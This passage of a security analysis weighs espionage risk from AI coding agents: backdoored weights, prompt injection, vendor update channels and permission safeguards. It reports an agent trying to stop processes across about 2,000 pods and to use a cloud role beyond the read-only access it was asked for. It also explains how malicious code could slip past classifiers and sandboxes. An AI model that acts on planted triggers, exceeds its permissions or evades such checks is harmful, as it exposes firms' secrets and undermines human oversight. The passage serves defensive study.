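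Matsuoka describes a similar experiment, Back-Reveal, on models from Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI. The researchers trained the models to look up stored user data and send it out when they encountered ordinary combinations of words. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and the models' scores on a general test fell by less than 1%. The users were fictional and the tools ran in a sandbox.

Matsuoka argues that data can escape in this way only if five things are true at once, so removing any one of them prevents the leak. The model must have access to a secret, the trigger must arrive, the system must let the model act, there must be a permitted route out, and somebody must be able to receive the data.

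Data can still leave the engineering firm even if its server is isolated, because the harness runs tool calls on laptops that are online. A compromised model could issue a tool call for a web request containing part of a file, and the harness would send it if its rules or the engineer allowed it. A harness from DefectDojo or Andrew Ng would do the same, so switching to one closes Moonshot's update channel but does not protect against a backdoor in the model's weights.

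Outside text can also take over a model that has no backdoor, by containing instructions that the model follows. Matsuoka cites a US government evaluation in which a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 tried to send out passwords or similar credentials in 37% of the relevant runs. The figure was 27% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and averaged 4% for the versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 in the same evaluation. These figures measure how easily the models were fooled, not what their developers intended. An investigator who found only the outgoing request might not be able to tell whether the behaviour was planted or the model was fooled by outside text.

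### Code that gets worse for some users

A model could also do damage without sending anything out. Park and Shih suggest that a developer could train a model to favour software packages or coding habits with weaknesses the developer already knows about. The firm using the model would then build those weaknesses into its own products, where an attacker could reach them. Isolating the model's server wouldn't help, because the code is meant to leave the server.

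The most widely discussed evidence of something like this is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The American security company tested the raw DeepSeek-R1 weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. It gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 120 different descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task and once with no description. It repeated every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts in total. Another language model graded the code, and was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

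DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no description, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentioning Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs also made the code significantly less secure.

The model gave 250 answers for each description, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra flawed programs. The most striking result among so many descriptions is probably partly due to chance. CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suspects that training the model to respect Communist Party values gave it negative associations with certain groups, which affected its work for them.

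In the forum post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes failing to repeat CrowdStrike's result with a colleague. They saw no noticeable difference from a control when they tried two of the triggers on 20 tasks, five times each, or in a separate security test with 282 samples. They caution that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that they had no security background.

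This failure is a reason to be less confident in the original finding, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A hundred answers per trigger are too few to reliably detect a rise from 19% to 27%. In one of the tests, about 85% of the code counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise.

Booz Allen ran a related study in May 2026 on four Chinese models and one American model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder had a vulnerability score 130% higher when the user seemed to work for the US government. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, while the score of the American model, Claude Opus 4.6, improved by 18%. The score of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of the model our firm installed, did not change. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score of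 all five.

According to Booz Allen's technical appendix, the models refused so often that only 1,016 of 3,389 runs could count towards the vulnerability scores. Those runs covered many tasks and descriptions, so individual comparisons may rest on only a few runs. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and says it has no proof that the flaws were intentional. The Chinese models also differed from one another, which weakens the case for using a model's nationality to predict its behaviour.

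These studies make it plausible that a frozen model can serve some users worse than others, but they don't show that anyone has deliberately made one do so.

### Searching the weights

An owner of open weights can at least look for a backdoor, and can do so at any time because the file does not change. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a practical scanner. The scanner relies partly on models leaking memorised training data, which may include the trigger. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* explains that the scanner needs access to the weights and cannot repair a model, so the main option after a positive result is to discard the model.

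*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model will leak its backdoor, using a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's own technique, which compares the suspect model with another model, did make that text stand out.

A more recent method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used it to recover part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but for none of 16 when the attacker had prepared for the method.

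Removing a backdoor may be hard even after someone finds it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with up to 24 billion parameters in which a harmless trigger switches the output language. The trigger largely worked through the same components the models normally use to handle languages, so there was no separate part to remove.

### How a backdoor differs from an update channel

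An attacker who plants a backdoor in a model has to decide what it will do before the developer publishes the weights, when nobody knows which firms will download them, what harness they will use or which files will be worth stealing. If the backdoor fails or somebody discovers its trigger, the attacker can't revise it in the copies users have already downloaded, and those copies remain as evidence.

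A vendor with an update channel can wait, choose one customer, write code for that customer's machines, and replace that code with a clean version the next day. Telemetry may help the vendor choose the customer.

People who think agent software restores access can accept the evidence on backdoors and still regard the update channel as more useful to a spy. They can add that a backdoor usually needs a harness to cause the most harm. Matsuoka agrees, noting that a hidden rule may do nothing in a model that cannot act, and that a model without a backdoor can still cause serious harm if it is easily tricked and its harness has too many privileges. Up to 5 August 2026, he found no public case of the full sequence he analyses, from a dormant instruction to destruction on many machines.

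The backdoor does give an attacker one advantage, because it survives anything a firm might do about updates, including pinning the software, blocking telemetry and moving to a fork. A firm that has done all three still has to limit what the model can make its harness do.

### Five questions that divide the views

Most of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

1. **What can the software reach?** If a coding tool can reach much less than antivirus software could, the comparison with Kaspersky is weak, and a backdoor in the weights has less to work with too.
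2. **How can the vendor change it after installation?** Pinning one version is enough only if new versions are the only way to change what the tool does. Remote settings, plugins and downloaded instructions might provide others.
3. **Would users notice a hidden change?** Published source code and many watchful users would make misuse risky for a vendor, unless the change reached only a few people or happened on the vendor's servers.
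4. **Who is likelier to misuse the channel, the vendor or an intruder?** The answer affects whether a buyer should care more about the vendor's country or about how well it protects its update servers.
5. **What does it cost to shut the vendor out?** If a firm can change harness or manage its own updates cheaply, the vendor's access really is optional. If the cost is high, most firms will probably keep the default.

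## What agent software can reach, compared with antivirus software

Kimi Code can read the source code and passwords that a spy would probably want from an engineering firm, even though it does not run in the kernel as Kaspersky's antivirus did. A fair comparison has to consider what each kind of software reaches in practice and whether the usual safeguards restrict the vendor or only the model.

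### How antivirus software works

Antivirus software has to catch a malicious program before it does any harm. On Windows, vendors have usually put part of their product in the kernel as a driver, a component that the operating system loads into its core. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why. Windows alerts the driver when a program starts or when something creates, changes or deletes a file, and the driver can block the action. The antivirus can scan a download as soon as the browser saves it. A driver can also load early in the boot process, ahead of malware that starts with the machine, and is hard to switch off, even for an attacker with administrator rights.

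As with Kaspersky's products, the vendor often sends out new detection patterns and may receive copies of suspicious files. So in normal operation, the software reads nearly everything on the machine, sends some of it out and constantly receives new instructions.

Kernel access is risky because a fault in the kernel can crash the whole machine, whereas Windows can close and restart an ordinary program that fails.

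### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for Falcon, which does much the same job as antivirus software. The update contained no new program code, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Falcon regularly downloads files of rules for detecting suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike classes as configuration data.

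One type of rule, introduced that February, had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed for five months because every rule of this type had accepted any value in the last field, so the program never needed the missing one. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list in memory, and crashed both itself and Windows.

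CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages. A staged release might have limited the damage to a small group of machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion, according to Channel Dive.

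The failure shows how much an update can do when nobody outside the vendor has to approve it, though it was an accident and so is no evidence that vendors turn hostile. Pinning the program to an older version did not always protect customers, because every Windows version since February had the flaw and could still receive the bad file and crash the machine. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files and lets customers choose when and where they arrive.

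A coding tool could not easily cause the same failure. If Kimi Code crashes, the engineer loses a session and the laptop keeps running.

Security software may eventually lose some of its special position too. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released a Windows platform that lets security products monitor files and programs, and block what they do, from outside the kernel. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Bitdefender and Sophos plan products for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike and ESET plan theirs for early 2027. Kernel drivers will not disappear soon, since CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its kernel-level protection.

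Moving antivirus software out of the kernel should make crashes less damaging, but it would do little to limit spying by a hostile vendor, because the product would still see files all over the machine. Kernel access matters more for surviving removal, hiding from other security tools and taking down whole machines.

### What a coding tool holds

Unless restricted, a coding tool can open any file that the engineer who started it can open. Guidance on Claude Code from the University of Vermont describes two routes to those files, the tool's built-in functions for reading and editing and a shell through which it can start other programs. Both routes reach the same files, including secrets, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

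The secrets on an engineer's laptop may be worth more than the code. They often include SSH keys, which let the holder log in to other computers, and credentials for cloud services and for publishing software. Anthropic gives SSH keys as an example of what a compromised agent could send out. If the engineer can publish a new version of the firm's product, a malicious tool may be able to do so too, which would spread the damage to customers who never installed the tool.

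Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three incidents inside the company that give some idea of this reach. In one, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In another, Claude was asked for read-only access to billing and tried to use a cloud role with full control of the account. An automatic check stopped both. These were the model's mistakes, but a malicious update to the tool could have tried to use the same accounts on purpose.

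Antivirus software has wider reach in other ways. It can usually read every user's files on a machine. A coding tool can't normally load a driver or turn off the firm's security software, but many engineers have administrator rights on their laptops, and a malicious tool could wait for one to type the password. Firms also tend to put antivirus on every computer, including those in the finance department and the director's office, whereas coding tools are mostly on engineers' machines.

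| | Antivirus software | Coding tool without a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel access | Usually has a driver there | None |
| Files | Nearly all files on the machine | All files the engineer can open |
| Credentials | Can read those stored in files, but has no normal reason to use them | Can read them, and uses some of them in ordinary work |
| Network | Contacts the vendor and can often monitor the machine's traffic | Contacts the model and the vendor, plus anything a shell command can reach |
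| Persistence | Starts with the machine and resists removal | Runs when the engineer starts it, but could edit startup files to run something at every login |
| Accepted reasons for sending data out | Analysing suspicious files and reporting threats | Sending the model prompts, code and the output of commands |

The coding tool goes furthest beyond antivirus software in the last row. An antivirus vendor would find it hard to explain uploading a firm's entire source code, but a coding tool sends source code to the model as part of its job. If the vendor hosts the model, it receives that code in normal use. A sandbox does not prevent this, because isolating Claude Code does not change what it sends to the model, as Anthropic warns.

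The engineering firm with its own copy of Kimi K3 can police the vendor's tool more easily, although hosting the weights doesn't reduce the tool's privileges. Moonshot should receive only small amounts of data from the firm, such as update checks, telemetry and web searches, so a large upload would stand out.

Prompts can also reveal a user's mood, which an antivirus product has little reason to record. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code. Developers who read it found that Claude Code appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

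### Antiy's tiers and the browser files

The Chinese antivirus firm Antiy has sorted Anthropic's products by how much they can see and do. Most of Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* concerns a hidden marker in Claude Code's prompts, and its tone is often political. Antiy says that it writes from the perspective of China's national security interests. It also makes a kind of software that needs at least as much trust as the products it criticises. Its four tiers are still a useful description:

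- **Chat on the web or a phone.** Claude sees what the user types, uploads or brings in from a connected service, and can only produce text and analyse files.
- **Claude Code.** It sees code, the output of commands and the project around them. It can change code and run commands.
- **Desktop products.** These may see the screen, files, email and calendars, and can click, delete and operate other applications.
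- **Claude in Chrome.** It sees web pages where the user has already logged in, and can act through the user's real accounts.

These tiers describe what each product lets the model do. They are less useful for judging what a hostile vendor could do, because Claude Code and the desktop application both run with the user's permissions. A malicious version of Claude Code could also look for stored email, unless the operating system protected that email separately.

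Antiy also examined a finding by security researcher Alexander Hanff. In April 2026, Hanff discovered that Claude Desktop for the Mac had written configuration files into the folders of seven browsers, including Chrome, Edge and Brave, without asking the user. The files let a browser extension start a helper program that runs outside the browser's restrictions, with all the user's rights. According to Antiy, Claude Desktop created folders even for browsers the user had not installed, and restored deleted files after a restart.

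Antiy reproduced the behaviour and rates the evidence for it as strong, but says nobody has shown that Anthropic used it to steal data. Antiy also makes the channel sound more active than it is, because browsers are designed so that nothing happens until an approved extension calls the helper program. Anthropic later added a setting to control the feature.

The episode shows more about permissions than about spying. Claude Desktop changed the configuration of other companies' programs. No approval prompt appeared because Anthropic's ordinary application code made the change, without any request from the model.

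### Approval prompts, automatic modes and sandboxes

Coding tools do have safeguards. In Claude Code, a model's request to run a shell command goes through these checks:

1. Claude Code compares the request with its permission rules, which can allow it, deny it or require a question to the user. Anthropic states that a deny rule holds in every mode.
2. If the rules don't decide the matter, the permission mode does. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate model, approves or blocks the request. In bypass mode, Claude Code skips nearly all prompts.
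3. If the user has turned on the sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses the command can reach.

Claude Code used to ask by default before running commands or changing files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and API users still had to opt in, although Anthropic planned to change their default later. Kimi Code still asks by default before making edits or running commands. OpenAI's Codex has a sandbox, an automatic mode called Auto-review and a Full Access mode.

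Anthropic changed its default because people were barely using the prompts as a check. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most requests are probably harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is stronger evidence because it shows they object when they think a decision deserves attention.

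Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

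The testers had less to lose than an engineer at work because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. Even so, the gap is large enough that a firm should not rely on an engineer to catch a bad command at the fiftieth prompt.

The classifier has limits too. According to Anthropic, it trusts by default only the working folder and the places where the project's code is already stored. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with invented attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. The attacks were deliberately harsh, so it may miss fewer in ordinary use.

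The sandbox doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, but it is off by default, and on Windows it needs a Linux layer. When it is on, commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any others the user adds, and they need approval to connect to new network addresses. They can still read the rest of the engineer's home folder unless an extra setting blocks it. Anthropic also lets Claude retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the permission mode, unless the user or an administrator turns this off. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

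### Whether the limits bind the vendor

Anthropic's tests measure only control over the model, not control over Anthropic. Anthropic states that Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules, so the vendor's own program does the checking, as with Kimi Code. A malicious version of Claude Code could open a file without creating a tool call, and neither the classifier nor even the most careful engineer would see a request.

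The built-in sandbox is only slightly better in this respect. The operating system enforces it, but Claude Code decides which commands run inside it. The program's own file tools run outside the sandbox. Local tool servers and hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments) also run outside it and have the user's full access. A hostile update could keep the model's commands in the sandbox while running its own code outside it.

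A firm can restrict the vendor's code by running all of Claude Code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, or in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The limits then apply to everything the tool starts, and an update cannot remove them as long as the firm controls the container or virtual machine. Anthropic also offers a package for this, but a firm that distrusts the vendor would do better to use a container from someone else.

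Even inside a container, the tool can read the project's code and any credentials the firm puts there. If the vendor hosts the model, the container must also allow a connection to the vendor, and the tool could send any data it can read over that connection. The engineering firm can prevent this because it runs the model itself. Its container could hold one project and allow connections only to the firm's own server, so Kimi Code could not send files outside the firm. Kimi Code would lose web search, and the engineers would need another way to publish their code.

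Containers also help only if people use them. Claude Code does not require one, so an organisation that wants to make containers compulsory has to use its own device management software to block the tool outside them. Otherwise an engineer can install a second copy directly on the laptop.

Antivirus software is much harder to restrict than a coding tool, because a scanner confined to one folder would protect only that folder. A coding tool can do most of its job with access to one project and a few network connections. This difference is the best argument against the comparison with Kaspersky, but it applies only to firms that restrict the tool.

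### What would settle the comparison

Researchers could compare the two kinds of software directly by setting up a realistic company with ordinary laptops, accounts and monitoring. One team would control an update to the company's antivirus product, and another would control an update to its coding tool. Each team would try to obtain source code, reach the company's servers and stay undetected for a month. The coding-tool team would repeat the exercise with the tool's built-in sandbox switched on, and again with the whole tool in a container.

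If both teams took the source code and server credentials from the default setup at about the same speed, the coding tool's lack of kernel access would matter little for espionage. If the coding-tool team failed because monitoring on the laptop caught it, kernel access would matter more than one would expect from the files and credentials the tool can reach. The container trial would show how much of the danger comes from the tool itself and how much from the way firms install it.

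The result would also depend on which credentials engineers keep on their machines. A laptop with permanent keys to the company's servers is a far better target than one whose credentials expire after an hour and cannot publish anything without a colleague's approval. A firm can check its exposure by listing every credential that a program running under an engineer's account could read or use.

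## How a vendor can change agent software after it is installed

A tool like Kimi Code can change in several ways after a firm has inspected it. The vendor can release a new version or send different settings, and plugins, skills and tool servers each change in their own way.

These routes differ in how much the user sees, what the software checks, and whether the vendor can aim a change at one person. Products vary, but these are the usual answers:

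| Route | What the user sees | What the software checks | Can the user hold one version? | Can the vendor single out one user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package registry | A new version number | That the files match the registry's record | Yes, by asking for an exact version | Not easily, because everyone downloads the same files |
| Program that replaces itself | A short notice, often afterwards | Anything from nothing to a signature | Usually, by turning updates off | Yes, if the vendor runs the download server |
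| Plugin catalogue | A name and a description | Depends on the catalogue | Sometimes | Depends on who hosts the files |
| Skill file | Readable text, for anyone who opens it | Often nothing | Yes, by keeping a local copy | Yes, if the vendor's server supplies it |
| Hosted tool server | The tools on offer and their results | Which server is answering | No | Yes |
| Remote configuration | Often nothing | Which server is answering | Rarely | Yes |

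### Package registries

Many coding tools reach engineers through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The vendor uploads a numbered version and the engineer's machine downloads it. The vendor can't reuse a version number for different contents, so a firm that asks for an exact version gets the same package every time.

The npm registry does not check whether a release is safe or whether the vendor meant to publish everything in it. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026 because Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update to the public registry. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the full source code in nearly 2,000 files. Anthropic blamed human error and said the release exposed no customer data or credentials. The mistake hurt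 Anthropic more than its users, but the registry would have distributed a malicious file in the same way.

A fixed version number also covers only what is in the package. The program can download more when it runs, and those downloads may not have fixed versions. The package may also be hard to inspect. Since April 2026, the Claude Code command has launched a native program that comes as a separate package for each platform, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026). The independent analysis *How Claude Code actually works* still recovers about 3,000 JavaScript modules from each release, but few customers will do that before every update.

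To hold agent software at one version, a firm also has to know which copy is running. *We upgraded the wrong copy of Claude Code* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a machine that turned out to have three copies. The update command moved one copy to version 2.1.283, while the agent kept running another at 2.1.282 and a third stayed at 2.1.177. Checking the version at the command line showed 2.1.283, the version of the updated copy rather than the one the agent was using. A firm could similarly pin one copy while its engineers run another that updates itself.

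### How Qwen Code updates itself

Qwen Code, Alibaba's counterpart to Kimi Code, has public source code. Its developers designed the current updater in a public discussion on a pull request, which is a proposed code change that other developers review before anyone merges it.

The proposal dates from 29 May 2026. As yiliang114 (2026), in *feat(cli): add standalone auto-update support*, explains, automatic updates did not work properly for people who had used Alibaba's own install script. Qwen Code assumed that they had installed it through npm and tried to update an npm copy. The new updater works like this:

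1. When Qwen Code starts, it looks for a file called manifest.json in the folders above the program. If the file is there, the program came from the install script.
2. If a newer version exists, the updater downloads it from Alibaba's cloud storage, or from GitHub if that fails.
3. It computes the SHA-256 checksum of the download and compares it with a published list.
4. It unpacks the new version in a temporary folder and runs it once, asking only for its version number.
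5. It renames the old program's folder and moves the new one into its place. If the move fails, it tries to put the old folder back. On Windows a small script makes the swap after the user exits.
6. It keeps the previous version, and on a Mac or Linux the user can return to it with a rollback command.

By default, Qwen Code installs updates without prompting the user. It then displays a message that the update succeeded and that the new version will run the next time the program starts. In a test on a Mac, updating from version 0.16.0 to 0.17.0 took 13.9 seconds.

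Most of these safeguards protect against accidents, and they do so fairly well. A lock file stops two updates from running at once, and the trial run should catch a program that cannot start. Rollback helps much more with a broken release than with a malicious one, because restoring the old files does not recover any data the new ones have already sent out. After a rollback, the tool might update itself again at the next start unless the user turns off automatic updates.

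Some firms install tools in a folder that ordinary users cannot change, which normally prevents a program from replacing itself. Qwen Code could get around this restriction, which should worry administrators. If automatic updates were on and it could not write to its npm folder, it would install a second copy in the user's home folder and edit the startup file of the user's command line so that the second copy ran first.

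An AI-written review on the pull request objected that these users had never chosen this form of installation and had not been asked for their consent. yiliang114 agreed that the switch could be improved but left that for later. A firm that relied on folder permissions to control the version could therefore have lost that control. Turning off automatic updates would have prevented the switch.

### A checksum from the same server

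The updater gets both the program and the list of checksums from the same place, which is enough to catch accidental damage. If the connection corrupts the program file on the way, its checksum won't match the one on the list, and the updater will reject it.

Suppose an attacker controls the server. The attacker replaces the program with a malicious one whose checksum is M, then puts M in the list. The updater computes M, finds it in the list and installs the program, because the check confirms only that the user received what the server sent.

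The engineering firm can check its copy of Kimi K3 against its own record. It has no such record for a new update, so someone else has to supply the correct value to check it against.

Code signing is usually used to protect updates from an intruder, but it does not protect users from the vendor, which controls the signing key. The vendor signs the list of checksums with a private key that it keeps off the download server, and the installed program checks the signature with the matching public key.

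Qwen Code included code to check signatures, but the public key in it was a placeholder for testing. The release team had not yet created the real one, and Alibaba was not publishing signatures. When the updater found no signature, it logged a warning and continued the update.

The developer wenshao, who reviewed the proposal, rated this a serious problem and wrote that a placeholder key gave "the appearance of signature verification without the substance." He wanted yiliang114 either to leave the updater off by default until Alibaba signed its releases or to include the real key in the same change. yiliang114 did neither, explaining that signing first needed work on Alibaba's release system. Users could set an environment variable to require signatures, but this would presumably have blocked all updates until Alibaba began signing releases.

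The updater checked a signature only if the server supplied one, so even with the real key added, an attacker who controlled the server could have bypassed the check by leaving the signature out. Signature checking protects against that attacker only if the updater refuses unsigned updates.

The trial run makes a weak check more dangerous because the updater starts the new program before installing it, so a malicious program could act even if the trial then failed. The trial also accepted anything that looked like a version number, without comparing it with the version the updater had asked for. A server could therefore have sent an old release with known flaws and labelled it as new. Another AI-written comment suggested comparing the two numbers, and yiliang114 left that for later too.

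### What Alibaba released

After the developers fixed several other problems, wenshao ran 97 tests on 2 June and declared the change ready to merge. The change then appeared in a preview of version 0.18.0, according to Qwen Code's *Release v0.18.0-preview.0*, and the full release followed. The preview's list of changes doesn't include signed releases. In the last test yiliang114 reported before the merge, the updater still skipped the missing signature.

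The first updater released to users probably relied on a checksum from the same server as the update. The project had reached Qwen Code's *Release v0.23.2* by September, and its developers may have turned on signing by then. A customer can check by looking for a signature file beside the current release's checksums, then testing whether the updater refuses a release when that file is missing.

According to Qwen Code's *qwen-code* repository, an automated job copies each release from GitHub to Alibaba's storage, then updates a pointer there that names the latest version. The install script reads this pointer when a user asks for the latest version. Anyone able to change the pointer could send new users to a different release, although people who ask for an exact version would be unaffected.

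### The updater in Kimi Desktop

In August 2026 the outlet RuntimeWire reported weaker protection in Kimi Desktop, a Moonshot product separate from Kimi Code. The application downloaded updates from files called "latest", which Moonshot could replace without changing their address. Windows updates had no checksum, and the updater did not enforce a signature. Three skill files updated the same way.

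A download file that the vendor can replace causes problems even without an attack. Two people who download "latest" on different days may get different programs, and an investigator who later visits the address will find only the current one. If the vendor numbered each version and kept the old ones, the investigator could request the version that a particular user had.

The unenforced signature is a more serious problem than the missing checksum. It left an attacker who replaced the file with one less obstacle, while a checksum from the same server would have caught only damaged downloads. Someone checking only the application's version could also miss a change to the skill files.

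RuntimeWire found no sign that anyone had used these weaknesses, and Moonshot did not reply to the outlet. RuntimeWire is still the only source for this account, and there does not appear to be a public fix. Moonshot has been changing how a similar application, Kimi Code Desktop, handles updates. Version 1.6.0, released on 3 December 2026, opens the release notes when a manual check finds a new version and asks the user to confirm the download, according to Releasebot's *Kimi Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026). This doesn't show whether Moonshot has changed Kimi Desktop.

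Other vendors' systems show that stronger designs are practical. According to *How Claude Code actually works*, Claude Desktop downloads virtual machine images from addresses that contain a hash, and gets the value for checking them from a separate address. An attacker might then have to tamper with two services, though Anthropic runs both. *rust release*, which appears to be a copy of OpenAI's release script for Codex, signs the Linux version with a tool called Cosign and the Mac version with an Apple certificate. Signing protects users only if something on their machines checks the signature and rejects a bad one.

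### Plugins and skills

A plugin catalogue lists the available plugins and where the harness can download them. Whoever maintains the catalogue can change an entry so that it links to different files. The plugin's author may also be able to change the files without anyone editing the catalogue. An engineer who adds five plugins from five authors may therefore have added five more update channels, and the harness's version number doesn't reflect changes made through them.

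Administrators can close some of these channels. Version 2.9.0 of the Kimi Code command-line tool, also released on 3 December, lets them restrict plugins and tool servers. They can also supply read-only plugins from a folder on the machine, so their firm decides when those plugins change. Administrators set these policies through files they put on each computer, so the policies work without a connection to Moonshot.

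Skills are easier to inspect than plugins that contain programs. An engineer can read a skill in a few minutes and save a copy to compare with later versions. But a skill can change the tool's behaviour without a reinstall. Kimi Code watches for new and updated skill files, and when a user reopens an old session, it now notifies the model of any skills that have changed in the meantime.

Skill files can also come with software that people install for another reason. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, offers a command-line program whose install script also installs a skill for AI agents unless the user opts out. The skill is probably useful, since it concerns the program the user wanted. But an engineer who thinks they are installing only the program is also giving an agent new instructions.

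An edit to a skill may change an agent's permissions as well as its instructions. The Qwen Code release that introduced the new updater also began automatically approving the tools that a skill declares. If someone added a tool to that declaration, the user might no longer see a prompt to approve it. A firm reviewing changes to skills should therefore check the declared tools as well as the instructions, and treat an added tool as a change to its permission rules.

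### Tool servers on somebody else's computer

A tool server that runs on the engineer's laptop is an ordinary program, and the engineer can usually keep it at one version. A hosted tool server runs on its operator's computers, so the operator can change it at any time without changing anything on the laptop.

An encrypted connection lets the harness check that it has reached the right server, but the harness can't check which code the server is running. The firm has no file to hash and no old version to go back to. If the engineer logs in, the operator also knows whose request it is answering and can treat that person differently.

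A hosted server that looks up technical documentation could give everyone the correct page for months, then give one customer a page with an instruction to run a harmful command. Sending this page would not put a program on the customer's laptop, and the command would run only if the model followed the instruction and the harness's permission rules allowed it. A hosted server therefore gives its operator less control than a self-updating harness gives its vendor, although the user has less chance to inspect the server.

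The list of tools can also change. Kimi Code 2.9.0 can pass on updated tool descriptions without disabling those tools. If a server adds tools during a session, Kimi Code now leaves the list it sends to the model unchanged, and models that cannot load tools mid-session get only a reminder that the new ones exist. Moonshot made this change to reuse stored prompts, not to protect users from the operator. This keeps the list steadier during a session, but a new session can start with a different one.

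### Remote settings in Claude Code

The leaked source code showed outsiders in unusual detail what Anthropic can change in Claude Code without publishing a new version. The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) relies on an analysis by a pseudonymous security researcher, Antlers. Anthropic declined to comment. The article describes what the code would allow, which is not evidence that Anthropic has misused it.

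For business customers, Claude Code can fetch managed settings from a server that Anthropic runs. Claude Code checks for changes every hour and applies them at once, without a restart. These settings can override others on the machine, which helps organisations that want the same restrictions on every laptop.

They can also set environment variables, which are values that affect how programs behave. One holds the address where Claude Code sends model requests, so changing it could send prompts, and the source code in them, to a different server. Another, PATH, lists where the computer looks for commands, so changing it could make an ordinary command name start a different program. A third, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux programs load an extra code file when they start. The last two would need a suitable program or file to be on the machine already, but another route might have put it there.

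Claude Code warns the user about changes it classes as dangerous, but Anthropic's code defines which changes those are, so an update could alter the definition. The Register reported that routine changes, including those to permissions and environment variables, appeared to happen without a notification.

Claude Code also has feature switches, which turn parts of the program on or off. A vendor can ship a new feature to everyone with its switch off, turn it on for a few people, and turn it off again if it fails. In the leaked code, Axios counted dozens of switches for unreleased features that seemed complete. According to The Register, Anthropic can change the switches during a session, including those that control the collection of usage data.

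*How Claude Code actually works* found 784 names in the system that handles switches and usage data in Claude Code version 2.1.81. Most only label events that the software reports. Others control behaviour, such as whether several agents can work as a team, whether colleagues' stored notes synchronise, and apparently whether a new permission system is active. The names are obscure, and the analysis suggests that Anthropic may have generated them automatically to avoid revealing what they do.

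A switch can only choose between behaviours that the program already contains. Someone who read the whole program could in principle find all of them, but could not find what a future update might add. To know how the program behaved for a particular user at a particular time, the reader would also have to know which switches were on. Pinning the program to one version does not solve this, because the vendor can still change the switches. Similarly, customers who had pinned CrowdStrike's Falcon to an older version still received the faulty rules file in July 2024.

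### Changes for one account

Claude Code can receive different settings for different accounts. According to *How Claude Code actually works*, it sends the user's login token to a server and requests data about the user. Most accounts get an empty response. The only field the analysis found in use lets Sonnet 4.6 take in up to a million tokens at once. Anthropic could use this field to offer that capacity to selected users before everyone else.

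That use is harmless, and the people selected probably welcome it. But the mechanism also lets Anthropic send one account a different instruction. The potential harm depends on which settings the program accepts. A field that only lengthens the model's input is not much use for spying, but a later version of the program could accept other fields.

A vendor would have little difficulty identifying a particular user. When Claude Code starts, it reports the account, the organisation, the version, the active switches and, if available, the user's email address. A vendor needs much of this information for ordinary support. For example, it needs to know which versions are running to tell which ones are failing.

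Staged releases like Kimi Code's create a similar conflict, because they require a way to give different users different versions. Releasing an update to a random 1% of users first is a sensible precaution, but a vendor with a list of customers could use the same kind of system to give a single chosen customer a different version. Customers therefore have reason to ask how a vendor selects the early group, rather than to object to all staged releases.

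### Old versions and downloaded skills

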